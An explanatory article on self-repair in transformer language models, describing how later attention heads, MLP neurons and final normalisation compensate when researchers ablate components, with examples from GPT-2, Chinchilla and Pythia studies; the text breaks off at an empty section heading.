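# Self-repair in language models after ablation of internal components

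## What does it mean for a language model to repair itself?

Self-repair occurs when later parts of a language model offset the loss of an earlier part during a single run. Researchers observe it when they disable one internal component of a trained model and compare the output with that of the intact model. The output often suffers much less than the missing component's own contribution would suggest, because later components now add something different from what they normally add. Disabling a component to see what goes wrong is a basic tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained network computes and how. Self-repair therefore complicates much of the field's work.

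GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the standard example. Given the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three of its attention heads, small units that copy information from one place in the text to another, help write that name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) disabled all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, "Mary" led "John" by 2.57 points on the model's internal scale, and disabling the three heads changed that lead by only 0.28. Eight other heads, which contribute little while the first three are working, compensated for most of the loss. Disabling the eight together with the three did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, did not change at any point.

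### What happens in one run

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. If the logit for "Mary" is 2.57 higher than the logit for "John", "Mary" is about thirteen times as probable.

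A transformer computes the logits from the input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes this design as standard for OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, though the companies have not published every architecture. The model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a "query" at the current position and compares it with a "key" at each position so far. Where the two match well, the head copies a third quantity, the "value", from that position to the current one. In the sentence about the store, the three heads match on the position of "Mary" and copy the name to the end of the text. The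 neurons in the MLP layer transform the information already at each position, without moving any between positions.

Attention and MLP layers each add their output to the vector they receive rather than replacing it, and the next layer reads the result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and points out that it is the original token vector plus the outputs of all layers so far. Heads within a layer work independently and their outputs are also added together, so the sum can be split further into the outputs of single heads, and an MLP layer's share into those of single neurons. A component is any part that adds to the stream in this way. Since every later layer reads from the same sum, removing one head can change the input, and so the output, of anything after it, but earlier layers are unaffected.

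At the end of the stack the model divides the final sum by a measure of its own size, a step called normalisation, and compares the result with a fixed direction for each token in the vocabulary. In the version that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, worked with, the logit of token *t* comes out as

$$\text{logit}_t=\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i w_t\cdot c_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j^2}$$

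where $c_i$ is the output of component *i* at the last position, $z$ is the sum of all these outputs, $d$ is the number of entries in the vector, and $w_t$ is the direction that belongs to token *t*. (GPT-2 uses a close relative, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average entry first.) With σ fixed, the logit is a plain sum with one term per component. But σ depends on the whole of $z$. Take one output away and the divisor usually changes as well, which rescales every term that remains.

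### Three ways to disable a component

Ablating a component means overwriting its output during a run and letting the rest of the run proceed as usual. The clean run is the run on the same prompt with nothing overwritten. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the three common replacements. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with its average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with its output on another prompt, drawn at random.

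*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently a neutral output for a component. Later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant background. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) raised this concern in *Interpretability in the Wild*, when they mapped the name-prediction task in GPT-2 small, and they found zero ablation noisy in practice. They used mean ablation, which removes what varies across prompts and keeps what is constant. For a head that outputs names, the average still carries the information that a name is coming, but not which name. The result therefore depends heavily on the prompts used for the average. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because one name always occurs twice in the original sentences and the average would have preserved that clue. Resample ablation substitutes a value that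 the component produces on some text, but this adds noise that depends on the text chosen. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts to reduce this noise.

Ablation can also cause damage beyond the loss of a component's information. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, in which later layers lose information about the prompt, from spoofing, in which the replacement value gives those layers false information or a combination of signals that did not occur in training. To estimate the damage from spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement value that did the least damage. For the median component on the name-prediction task, this constant caused only 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation, 17.7% of that of resample ablation and 33.0% of that of mean ablation. All four methods delete the same information about the prompt, so spoofing accounts for the extra damage from the other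 three, which was most of the damage they measured for a typical component.

Ablation methods also differ in how much of a component's signal they remove. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) paired true statements with false ones and placed each intervention on a scale where +1 is the component's clean value, 0 carries no information about which statement is true, and −1 is the component's value for the opposite statement. The positions of zero and mean ablation on this scale varied from prompt to prompt. A measurement of self-repair is therefore specific to the ablation used, and measurements made with different ablations are not directly comparable.

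### Direct effect and total effect

One measure of how much a component matters is its direct effect on a token's logit. This is the component's own term in the logit formula, $w_t\cdot c_i/\sigma$, which is what its output adds to the logit with every other component held fixed. A researcher can calculate it from the clean run, with nothing ablated. To measure the total effect, one ablates the component, recomputes everything after it on the altered stream, and records how far the logit moves. In McGrath and colleagues' description, the total effect includes changes that reach the output by any causal path, through any number of later layers, while the direct effect includes only the change that goes straight down the residual stream.

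In a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect on most prompts and layers. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the component's own term and may also remove input that later components need, which should lower the logit further. The two effects would be equal if no later component used the output and σ stayed the same.

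A total effect smaller than the direct effect has few possible explanations, because the logit is a sum. If removing a term of 0.5 lowers the sum by only 0.2, then the other terms have risen by a total of 0.3, or the divisor has changed, or both. Only the later components and the final normalisation could have changed, so finding the cause means comparing their terms on the runs with and without the ablation.

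Comparing direct and total effects works best for components near the end of the model. Early layers in the Chinchilla model had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they influence the output mainly through later layers that use their results. Such a layer has little direct contribution to restore, so the comparison shows little about whether later layers have taken over the processing it did for them.

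### The formula

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the gap between the two effects into a number:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Self-repair is the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in that head's own direct effect. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on text unrelated to the prompt, which adds close to nothing to the correct token's logit. The change in direct effect is therefore roughly the original direct effect with its sign reversed. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 logits on the clean run and about zero after ablation, a change of −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means later changes in the model have replaced three fifths of the head's original contribution.

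Before measuring repair, Rushing and Nanda shift all the logits at a position so that their average is zero. Without this step, an equal rise in every logit would count as repair of the correct token, even though it leaves every probability unchanged.

The result can be negative or larger than the original loss. The table shows the possibilities with invented numbers, except for the second row, which is Rushing and Nanda's example.

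| Head's direct effect on the clean run | Change in logit after ablation | Self-repair | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No net response |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial repair of a head that lowered the logit |

In the fourth row, the logit falls by more than the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, meaning that later components perform worse because of the ablation. This matches the ordinary expectation about total effects, and spoofing is one way it could arise. The last row has the same value for a different reason. Here the head was lowering the correct token's logit, so removing it should have raised the logit by 0.5, but later changes cancelled part of the gain. A negative value therefore can't be interpreted without knowing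 the sign of the original direct effect.

Overcorrection means that the model gives the correct token a higher score without the head than with it. Rushing and Nanda saw this on individual pieces of text. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) also found it in averages, after ablating heads that retrieve the right name in Pythia-410M, a small, openly released model. Where the ablated heads' lost contribution was 0.5 logits, the rest of the model restored about 0.55, so the right name's lead was slightly larger than before the ablation.

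Gupta and colleagues use the same arithmetic, defining total repair as the difference between the measured score and a no-response baseline, which is the clean score minus whatever the ablated heads no longer contribute. When they ablated large numbers of name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, the measured score stayed positive even though the baseline dropped below zero, which means that without repair the wrong name would have scored higher on average.

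Their method also covers partial damage. In a test on Pythia-410M, they rounded the weights of ten heads to coarse 4-bit values, as engineers do to reduce the computing resources a model needs. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54, which leaves 1.16 logits of repair. The rounding scheme was deliberately poor, so the result doesn't indicate how much damage practical compression would do. The test shows that compensation also occurs when a component's weights are degraded, not only when its output is overwritten.

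All these figures measure net effects. After an ablation, some later components may push the correct token up while others push it down, so self-repair can be zero even when later components change a good deal. A positive figure also doesn't identify the cause of the repair. A later head may have started copying the name, a component that was suppressing the name may be suppressing it less, or the divisor may have shrunk.

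### Redundancy and retraining

Plain redundancy can look much like self-repair from outside. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes an artificial network built with redundant pairs, in which a module works as long as either member of a pair survives. Damaging both members removes the function, but damaging only one has little effect, even if the survivor does nothing new.

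A similar case in a language model would be two heads that each add 0.5 logits to the right name when the name needs only one of them to rank first. If we ablate one head, the name still ranks first, but its logit falls by the full 0.5, so self-repair is zero. Someone who checked only whether the answer was still correct could mistake this for self-repair.

Ablating both sets of heads does not distinguish self-repair from redundancy either, because a redundant system would also show the outsized damage seen when all eleven heads in GPT-2 small are removed. Telling them apart requires comparing the surviving components' outputs with and without the ablation. If the outputs shift to offset the loss, the model has repaired itself; if they stay the same, it had spare capacity. The eight extra heads are a case of self-repair, since Wang and colleagues found that such heads do not normally move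 the name to the output but do so once the main heads are ablated. McGrath and colleagues drew this distinction when they described their model as showing "not just redundancy but actively self-repairing computations".

Networks can also recover from damage through further training, and in that case their weights do change. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), researchers deleted the neurons that two small models relied on most to recognise names of people, places and the like. Performance collapsed, but it improved markedly within two passes through the training data and matched or exceeded the original level after eight, as the lost concepts moved to neurons in earlier layers.

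Engineers who shrink models use the same effect on purpose and call it healing. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes models that were briefly fine-tuned after losing a quarter of their layers. After fine-tuning, the method used to pick the layers hardly mattered, and even a random choice was competitive. When the researchers removed half the layers, the method mattered again. The best one kept 42.2% of normalised performance, while random removal kept 20.5%.

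Self-repair happens during the forward pass in which the component is ablated, and it doesn't change the model's weights. If the researcher removes the ablation and runs the same prompt again, the model produces its original logits. Healing, by contrast, requires data and many rounds of weight updates.

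## What did the first ablation experiments find?

Researchers first found self-repair by accident. In 2022, Wang and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research were mapping how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. As a check, they disabled the heads that write the answer, but the model still gave it. A year later, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered the same problem in a model more than fifty times as large while trying to automate ablation studies. Rushing and Nanda then looked for the effect in ordinary text and reported in 2024 that it was common but irregular.

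### The name-prediction circuit

Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit, a subset of a model's components that can produce a particular behaviour without the rest. They chose indirect object identification (IOI), a task simple enough to describe in three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They generated the test sentences from 15 templates, drawing names from a list of 100 and places and objects from a short list of common words.

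The main measure was the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average margin of 3.56, and it gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. To find the heads that produce the answer, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a technique they named path patching. They ran the model on a test sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names. They kept every other head's output fixed and let the MLP layers recompute theirs. If the margin fell, the head had been sending information about the right name to the logits without going through any later head. This approximately measures the head's direct effect.

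Three heads stood out, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10 (counting from zero). From the last position in the sentence, they directed an average of 59% of their attention to the right name. Wang and colleagues also tested whether these heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at the position of a name, passed it through a head's weights as though the head attended to nothing else, and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The name was among them more than 95% of the time for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name-mover heads. Two other heads, in layers 10 and 11, lowered the score of whichever name they attended to.

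The team traced the inputs of the name-mover heads in the same way and found earlier heads that detect the repeated name, and others that steer the name-mover heads' attention away from it. The finished circuit contained 26 heads.

### Eight backup heads

Most types of head in the circuit came in several copies, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any. They mean-ablated all three name-mover heads at once, and to their surprise the margin fell by only 5%.

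They then repeated the path patching with the three heads still disabled. Heads that had contributed a little to the right name's score were now the main contributors. Of the two heads that normally lower that score, one lowered it less and the other now raised it. The team picked out eight of the heads that now favoured the right name and called them backup name-mover heads.

Wang and colleagues counted eight heads because they included every head whose effect on the margin exceeded 2% after the ablation and that did not already belong to another class, a choice they describe as arbitrary. The eight heads are a mixed group. Four behave much like the name-mover heads. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. One favours the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and the last attends to that name's second mention. They share a response to the ablation, but Wang and colleagues could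 not identify the mechanism that produced it.

The discovery also showed that the usual test of a circuit can miss backup heads. In this test, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the rest still performs the task. The 26-head circuit passed with 87% of the full model's margin. But a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the two heads that make the right name less likely, came even closer, with a margin only 0.1 away from the full model's.

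The effect of leaving the backup heads out of a circuit shows only when the name-mover heads are removed from both the circuit and the full model. The full model still produces the right name, but the smaller circuit cannot. Wang and colleagues used this kind of comparison to test whether a circuit was complete, and their own circuit failed the hardest version of the test. They searched for the sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most, and found that the margins favoring the right name differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. Evidently more of the model can contribute to the task than the 26 heads they had identified.

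### Where the lost logits came from

Gong and colleagues studied the same heads again in 2026 and described the compensation in more detail. They used one sentence template and zero ablation, whereas Wang and colleagues had used 15 templates and mean ablation, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable. Disabling the three name-mover heads lowered the margin by 11% in the 2026 study, compared with 5% in the earlier one.

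The table breaks down the margin by parts of the model, before and after the ablation. The row for all other components is the margin minus the heads' contributions, and the figures are rounded.

| Part of the model | Clean run | Name-mover heads ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name-mover heads | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
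| All other components | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

On the clean run, the three name-mover heads accounted for almost the whole margin between the two names, because the contributions from the rest of the model nearly cancelled out. Removing these heads would have left the two names about level without compensation, but the backup heads roughly tripled their contribution.

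The backup heads accounted for slightly less than half of the response. The combined effect of the other 133 heads changed slightly more, from lowering the right name's score to raising it. Some of that change probably comes from the two heads that lower the score, since Wang and colleagues had seen both weaken. The figures also include any change in the final normalisation, because Gong and colleagues calculated each run's contributions with that run's own divisor.

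A rise in a head's contribution doesn't prove that the output depends on it. To test whether the output depended on the eight backup heads, Gong and colleagues disabled the name-mover heads again while holding the backup heads at their clean-run outputs so they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57, about twice the damage from disabling the name-mover heads alone. That is less than the 1.11 logits the backup heads had gained, presumably because later components made up for part of the difference.

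The joint ablation mentioned at the start of the report tested this differently and gave a similar result. Ablating all eleven heads together produced a loss of 1.30, while the losses from ablating them one at a time added up to only 0.67. For randomly chosen sets of the same size, the joint loss was about equal to the sum of the separate ones. Ablating the eight backup heads together, with the name-mover heads intact, produced a loss of only 0.30.

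Even then, about half of the original margin remained, so eleven heads are not enough to account for the model's ability to pick the right name. This agrees with the failed completeness test.

For example, one backup head in layer 10 raised its direct contribution to the margin from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name-mover heads were ablated. On the clean run, it already gave 29% of its attention to the right name. *Copy Suppression* (2023) offers evidence from GPT-2 small's weights that the name-mover heads' output reduces the backup heads' attention to that name, so that ablating the name-mover heads increases it.

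### Whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model

These experiments covered one small model and one artificial kind of sentence, and Wang and colleagues left open whether the effect occurred elsewhere. McGrath and colleagues found it in their Chinchilla model when it was recalling facts. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, and cut off the end of each statement for the model to complete. A typical prompt names the baseball player Honus Wagner and ends with "professionally plays the sport of".

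They ablated whole layers rather than single heads, and followed the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. Their procedure compares each layer's contribution before and after an ablation:

1. Run the model on the prompt and calculate the direct effect of every attention layer and every MLP layer on the top token's logit. This gives a profile of the clean run, layer by layer.
2. Choose one layer, replace its output at the last position with its output on a different prompt, and let all later layers recompute.
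3. Calculate the profile again, and average it over 15 substitute prompts.
4. Subtract the clean profile from the new one.

Ablating a layer reduces its own contribution to about zero. Any other difference between the profiles is a response to the ablation, and comparing the profiles shows which layer produced it.

When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, the contribution of attention layer 20 rose substantially, while those of the other attention layers barely changed. Many MLP layers that lowered the top token's logit on the clean run lowered it less after the ablation. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables components during training. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the effect.

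These first results came from a few examples, in which the team had ablated layers with large direct effects, and they called the evidence "largely anecdotal". They then ablated every layer on every prompt and added up the responses. For an ablation at layer *k*, the total compensation is

$$\text{compensation}_k=\sum_{l\ \text{after}\ k}\left(\text{DE}_l^{\text{ablated}}-\text{DE}_l^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

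where $\text{DE}_l$ is the direct effect of layer *l*, and the sum includes both the attention layers and the MLP layers that come after the ablation.

For each ablated layer, this gives 1,209 pairs of numbers, one pair per prompt, showing how much the layer had contributed and how much later layers made up for its loss. McGrath and colleagues fitted a straight line to each layer's pairs. The slope estimates what share of each lost logit the later layers restore. The variance explained measures how closely the individual prompts follow the line, so it can be high even when the slope is modest.

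The effect was strongest at the middle layers, where later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, which means compensation did not fully restore the output.

The fit was closest at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance, so the layer's contribution on a given prompt predicted the response to its removal quite accurately. McGrath and colleagues attribute this figure to the Hydra effect, a name that usually refers to attention layers replacing one another, but they report that almost all of the response to ablating layer 23 came from MLP layers. Later attention layers played a larger part when the ablation was earlier in the model.

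The linear relation was weak in early and very late layers, because early layers have little direct effect to restore and very late layers have few components after them that can compensate.

The name comes from the Hydra, the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off. McGrath and colleagues concede in a footnote that it isn't "completely mythologically accurate", because sometimes only one head grows in importance and because the compensation falls short on average. The model usually ends up somewhat weaker after an ablation, unlike the Hydra, which grew stronger with each cut.

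A rise in layer 20's total doesn't show which of its many attention heads changed. Because the method tracks only one token's logit, it also doesn't show whether layer 20 supplies other information that layer 18 would normally have passed on to later layers. McGrath and colleagues note that distinguishing these possibilities would take experiments with several ablations at once. They also asked how often the effect occurs across the whole range of text a model trains on, since their prompts were all short statements of fact.

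### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, the large collection of text used to train the Pythia models. They compared each attention head's direct effect with the change in the correct next token's logit after resample ablation of that head.

In a plot of the average change in the logit against the average direct effect, heads without repair should lie on a line with a slope of −1, and fully repaired heads should lie on the horizontal axis. Many heads lay between the two. The same pattern appeared in Pythia-410M, GPT-2 medium and Llama-7B, though the sample of text for Llama-7B was smaller.

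Any one head makes a large direct contribution on only a small fraction of tokens, so averages over all text can hide what happens on those tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore also looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers showed repair on these tokens too, though these figures do not represent an average over all text.

Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer of Pythia-1B. The attention and MLP layers in each block of this model read the same input, so no attention or MLP layer comes after the heads in the final block. The repair therefore came from the final normalisation, the only later step that can compensate for ablating these heads.

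Repair was also partial, as it had been in the Chinchilla model. On average, ablating a repaired head still left a small but noticeable change in the logit. The team found no rule for how large the repaired share would be. It varied between heads, so the Chinchilla results can't be generalized into a rule such as "later components restore 70% of the direct effect of every late head".

The differences between individual tokens were larger still. For four heads in Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens individually. Two of the heads showed clear repair on average, but the amount ranged from almost none on some tokens to overcorrection on others. For the other two, the head's direct effect on a token was not clearly related to how much the logit changed when the head was ablated. One of these, in layer 20, had substantial direct effects, which suggests that the model sometimes compensates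 almost completely for the head's removal.

McGrath and colleagues found that direct effects poorly matched the effects of ablation in many layers. One possible explanation was that removing a whole layer is too drastic. Rushing and Nanda found no better match when they removed a single head, although they had expected one.

This is compatible with the close fit at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model. The two studies used different models and kinds of text, removed different amounts of the model, and tracked different tokens (the model's own first choice in one case and the actual next word in the other). Any of these differences could explain why one result looks so much more regular, and neither study varied them one at a time.

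The irregularity also makes it hard to sum up repair in a single percentage. If a head contributes 0.01 logits to a token and later changes add 0.1, the repaired share is 1,000%, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. When Rushing and Nanda report repair as a share of a head's direct effect, they include only the tokens with the highest direct effects and limit each token's share to between 0 and 100%. They warn that the results indicate a direction more than a precise size.

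The survey did not compare models of different sizes after the same amount of damage. Gupta and colleagues have since done so for the name-prediction task, and found that the larger models recovered less of what they had lost.

Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small sometimes move names in general text even when nothing is ablated. They could also trigger this by giving the backup heads the residual stream that the name-mover heads normally read. They give no figures for how often either happens. Still, "backup" seems to describe what these heads do in one kind of sentence, and moving names seems to be part of what they normally do.

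Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism or to follow simple rules. Ahmad and colleagues disputed this in October 2026. They argue that the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated one, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. In the name-prediction circuit, seven of the ten heads that their method could reach fit this description.

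## Which parts of the model make up for the loss?

Researchers have traced self-repair to four sources. After an ablation, some of the remaining heads and MLP layers raise the right answer's score more than they do on the clean run. Attention heads that lower the scores of predicted tokens lower them less. Some MLP neurons stop cancelling part of the ablated component's output. The model's final normalisation divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution.

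All four can occur in the same run, and the final logit alone isn't enough to tell which did. The evidence about the heads comes mostly from the name-prediction task, while the evidence about neurons and normalisation comes mostly from ordinary text.

### Backup heads

In GPT-2 small, the backup response appears to begin with a change in attention. On the clean run, the name-mover heads write "Mary" to the residual stream at the last position of the sentence. Later heads form their queries from this stream. The name-mover heads' output makes the backup heads' queries match the position of "Mary" less well, so these heads copy little of the name. Ablating the name-mover heads removes their output from the queries, so the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy the name to the output.

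*Copy Suppression* tests the link between name-mover heads and backup heads using only the model's weights. The test covers 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary. For each name, it calculates what a name-mover head would write after copying that name, what query a later head would form from this output, and how well the query would match each of the 141 names. The later head attends to the copied name if that name ranks near the top, and avoids it if it ranks near the bottom. For the backup heads, the copied name ranked near the bottom, so these heads avoid names that the name-mover heads have copied.

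The name-mover heads raise the logit of "Mary" by writing in the direction that belongs to that token. When the researchers removed only this direction from what the later heads' queries received, most backup heads hardly responded. The signal that holds the backup heads back must therefore lie mainly in the rest of the name-mover heads' output, and the paper does not establish what that part represents.

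The backup response also depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name-mover heads in depth, in damage to the margin when ablated, and in how far their ablation shifted the model's output. They then scored every remaining head by how much more its own ablation mattered once the three heads were removed. A randomly chosen backup head outscored a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time when the name-mover heads were removed, but only about 40% of the time, slightly below chance, when the substitute sets were removed. The backup heads also contributed more as more of the name-mover heads were removed, while the contribution of random comparison heads stayed flat.

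MLP layers can also contribute, but their share varies widely. They made almost no net difference in GPT-2 small, but supplied nearly all of the response when McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 23 of the Chinchilla model. They compensated by lowering the top token's logit less than they had before the ablation, unlike a backup head that starts copying a name.

### Copy suppression

Attention heads can repair a loss in the same way, by subtracting less. *Copy Suppression* examines one of the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the right name's score, known as L10H7 (layer 10, head 7), and finds that it lowers predicted tokens in ordinary text as well. The paper's example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". The head acts on it in three steps:

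1. Components in earlier layers raise the logit of a token that is already in the text, in this case "love".
2. L10H7 forms its query from a residual stream that now contains this prediction. The query matches the earlier "love", so the head attends to it.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of the token it attends to, which leaves "war" with a better chance.

The model's weights are evidence for both the attention and the suppression. For 95.72% of the tokens in the vocabulary, a query built from the prediction of a token matches that same token better than any other. For 84.70%, attending to a token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When the researchers removed everything the head does except these two things and ran the model on web text, the head kept 76.9% of its original effect on the model's predictions.

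A head of this kind produces self-repair by working as it normally does. In the name-prediction task, the name-mover heads raise the logit of "Mary", and L10H7 and a similar head in layer 11 attend to "Mary" and lower that logit again. Without the name-mover heads, there is less of a prediction to suppress, so these two heads lower the logit less. The researchers showed this by replacing only the input that the two heads received from the name-mover heads, using output from sentences with unrelated names. On the clean run, both heads attend more to "Mary" than to "John". After the replacement, L10H7's attention to "Mary" was only 0.08 higher than its attention to "John", and the layer 11 head attended to the two names almost equally.

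To estimate how much of the repair comes from these two heads, the researchers compared each later component's contribution to the margin before the ablation, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$. A component's share of the self-repair is

$$\text{share}_c=\frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_i (y_i-x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all components after the name-mover heads. The two suppressing heads together accounted for 39%. This is a share of the net change. Components whose contributions fall after the ablation reduce the denominator, so the shares of all those that rise add up to more than 100%. The figure also comes from a single task in a single small model.

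Copy-suppression heads and backup heads react to the same loss in opposite ways, but both reactions favour the right name:

| | Copy-suppression heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the name-mover heads on their attention to the name | Increases it | Reduces it |
| Effect on the name's logit when they attend to it | Lower it | Raise it |
| Change after the name-mover heads are gone | Attend less, lower it less | Attend more, raise it more |

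An experiment in the Pythia models suggests another difference between copy-suppression heads and backup heads. Gupta and colleagues studied a group they call retrieval heads, chosen by their attention to the names. The strongest of these do the same job as the name-mover heads. The team removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads, so the rest of the model still received it. The copy-suppression heads then suppressed the right name less, as expected if they respond directly to the prediction. The backup heads either didn't respond or contributed slightly less than before.

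Backup heads in the Pythia models therefore seem to react to changes that the ablation causes elsewhere in the model, and losing the direct input isn't enough to trigger them. By contrast, the weights of GPT-2 small suggest a direct link from the name-mover heads to the backup heads. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the models differ and the weight test shows the direction of a link without measuring how much it matters in an actual run. But the attention account of backup in GPT-2 small may not hold for other models.

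The copy suppression account is also incomplete. If L10H7 simply responded to the prediction of "Mary", the direction for that token should explain why the head attends to "Mary" more than to "John". But when the researchers split the name-mover heads' output into that direction and the rest, the rest had slightly more influence on this preference.

Copy suppression can also compensate for the loss of a suppressing head. When L10H7 lowers a token's logit, the head in layer 11 has less to suppress. Ablating L10H7 leaves the prediction stronger, so the later head often suppresses it more. If the token is correct, this counts as negative self-repair.

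Copy suppression also occurs outside GPT-2 small. A weight test on GPT-2 medium identified two of the three heads that push most strongly against the correct name. The effect is weaker in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so copy suppression doesn't depend on dropout.

### Erasure and anti-erasure

In erasure, a later component cancels part of an earlier one's output, as when a head lowers a logit because an earlier head raised it. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds *x* to a token's logit, and a later component that reads its output subtracts 0.7*x*, for a net gain of 0.3*x*. When the early component is ablated, the later one may have nothing to cancel and so subtract nothing. The logit then falls by only 0.3*x* rather than *x*, so self-repair is 0.7*x*. Rushing and Nanda call this weakening of the cancellation anti-erasure.

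Anti-erasure only works if the later component depends on the earlier one. Suppose a third component, further upstream, causes both the addition and the subtraction. Ablating the component that adds *x* then leaves the subtraction in place, so the logit falls by the full *x* and there is no self-repair. A component that lowers the correct token's logit on the clean run is therefore only a candidate for anti-erasure, and an ablation is needed to show that it takes part.

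McGrath and colleagues first saw whole MLP layers make up for a loss, and Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in single neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. In the Pythia models the activation rarely goes far below zero, so a neuron can make up for a loss in two main ways. It can become more active if its vector promotes the correct token, or less active if its vector suppresses that token. The second way is called anti-erasure.

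Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Pythia-160M just before the final MLP layer and selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most. For each token, they found the neuron with the largest repair. In most cases, this neuron had lowered the correct token's logit on the clean run and lowered it less after the ablation. Choosing the neuron whose contribution rose the most makes a low starting contribution more likely, but not necessarily a negative one, since a neuron that already raised the logit could have become more active. The layer as a whole almost always raised the correct token's logit on the clean run, so its total would not have revealed any erasure by individual neurons.

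A small number of neurons accounted for much of the repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in each of four models and examined the neurons in the final MLP layer, using the 2% of tokens on which the head had its highest direct effects. In Llama-7B, whose final layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that repaired most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of these tokens. A few top neurons often accounted for nearly all of the layer's repair. Rushing and Nanda offer this last finding as an impression and give no summary figure, because they found that small changes in the set-up could alter it.

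Other neurons in the layer also change. By their estimate, roughly 60% of the neurons barely changed, while the other 40% each changed a little, some up and some down, so that the changes largely cancelled out. In Pythia-410M, the 1,000 neurons that repaired most, out of 4,096, accounted for only about half of the layer's total change, counting both increases and decreases. So a few neurons can match a layer's net repair even though most of the change happens in other neurons.

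In three of the four models, the neurons that repaired most usually lowered the correct token's logit on the clean run, but in Llama-7B only the top-ranked neuron did so on average. Anti-erasure may therefore explain less of the repair in Llama-7B, even though the repair is still concentrated in a few neurons.

The neurons involved also change from one prompt to the next. For the head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons in the last layer that repaired most in each case. No neuron appeared in more than 16% of these lists, although the same ones often recurred within a single prompt. The neurons may vary because different ones suppress different groups of related tokens, as other researchers have found in GPT-2 models. A researcher who identifies the repairing neurons on one prompt therefore can't expect to block self-repair on another by holding the same neurons fixed.

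### The final normalisation

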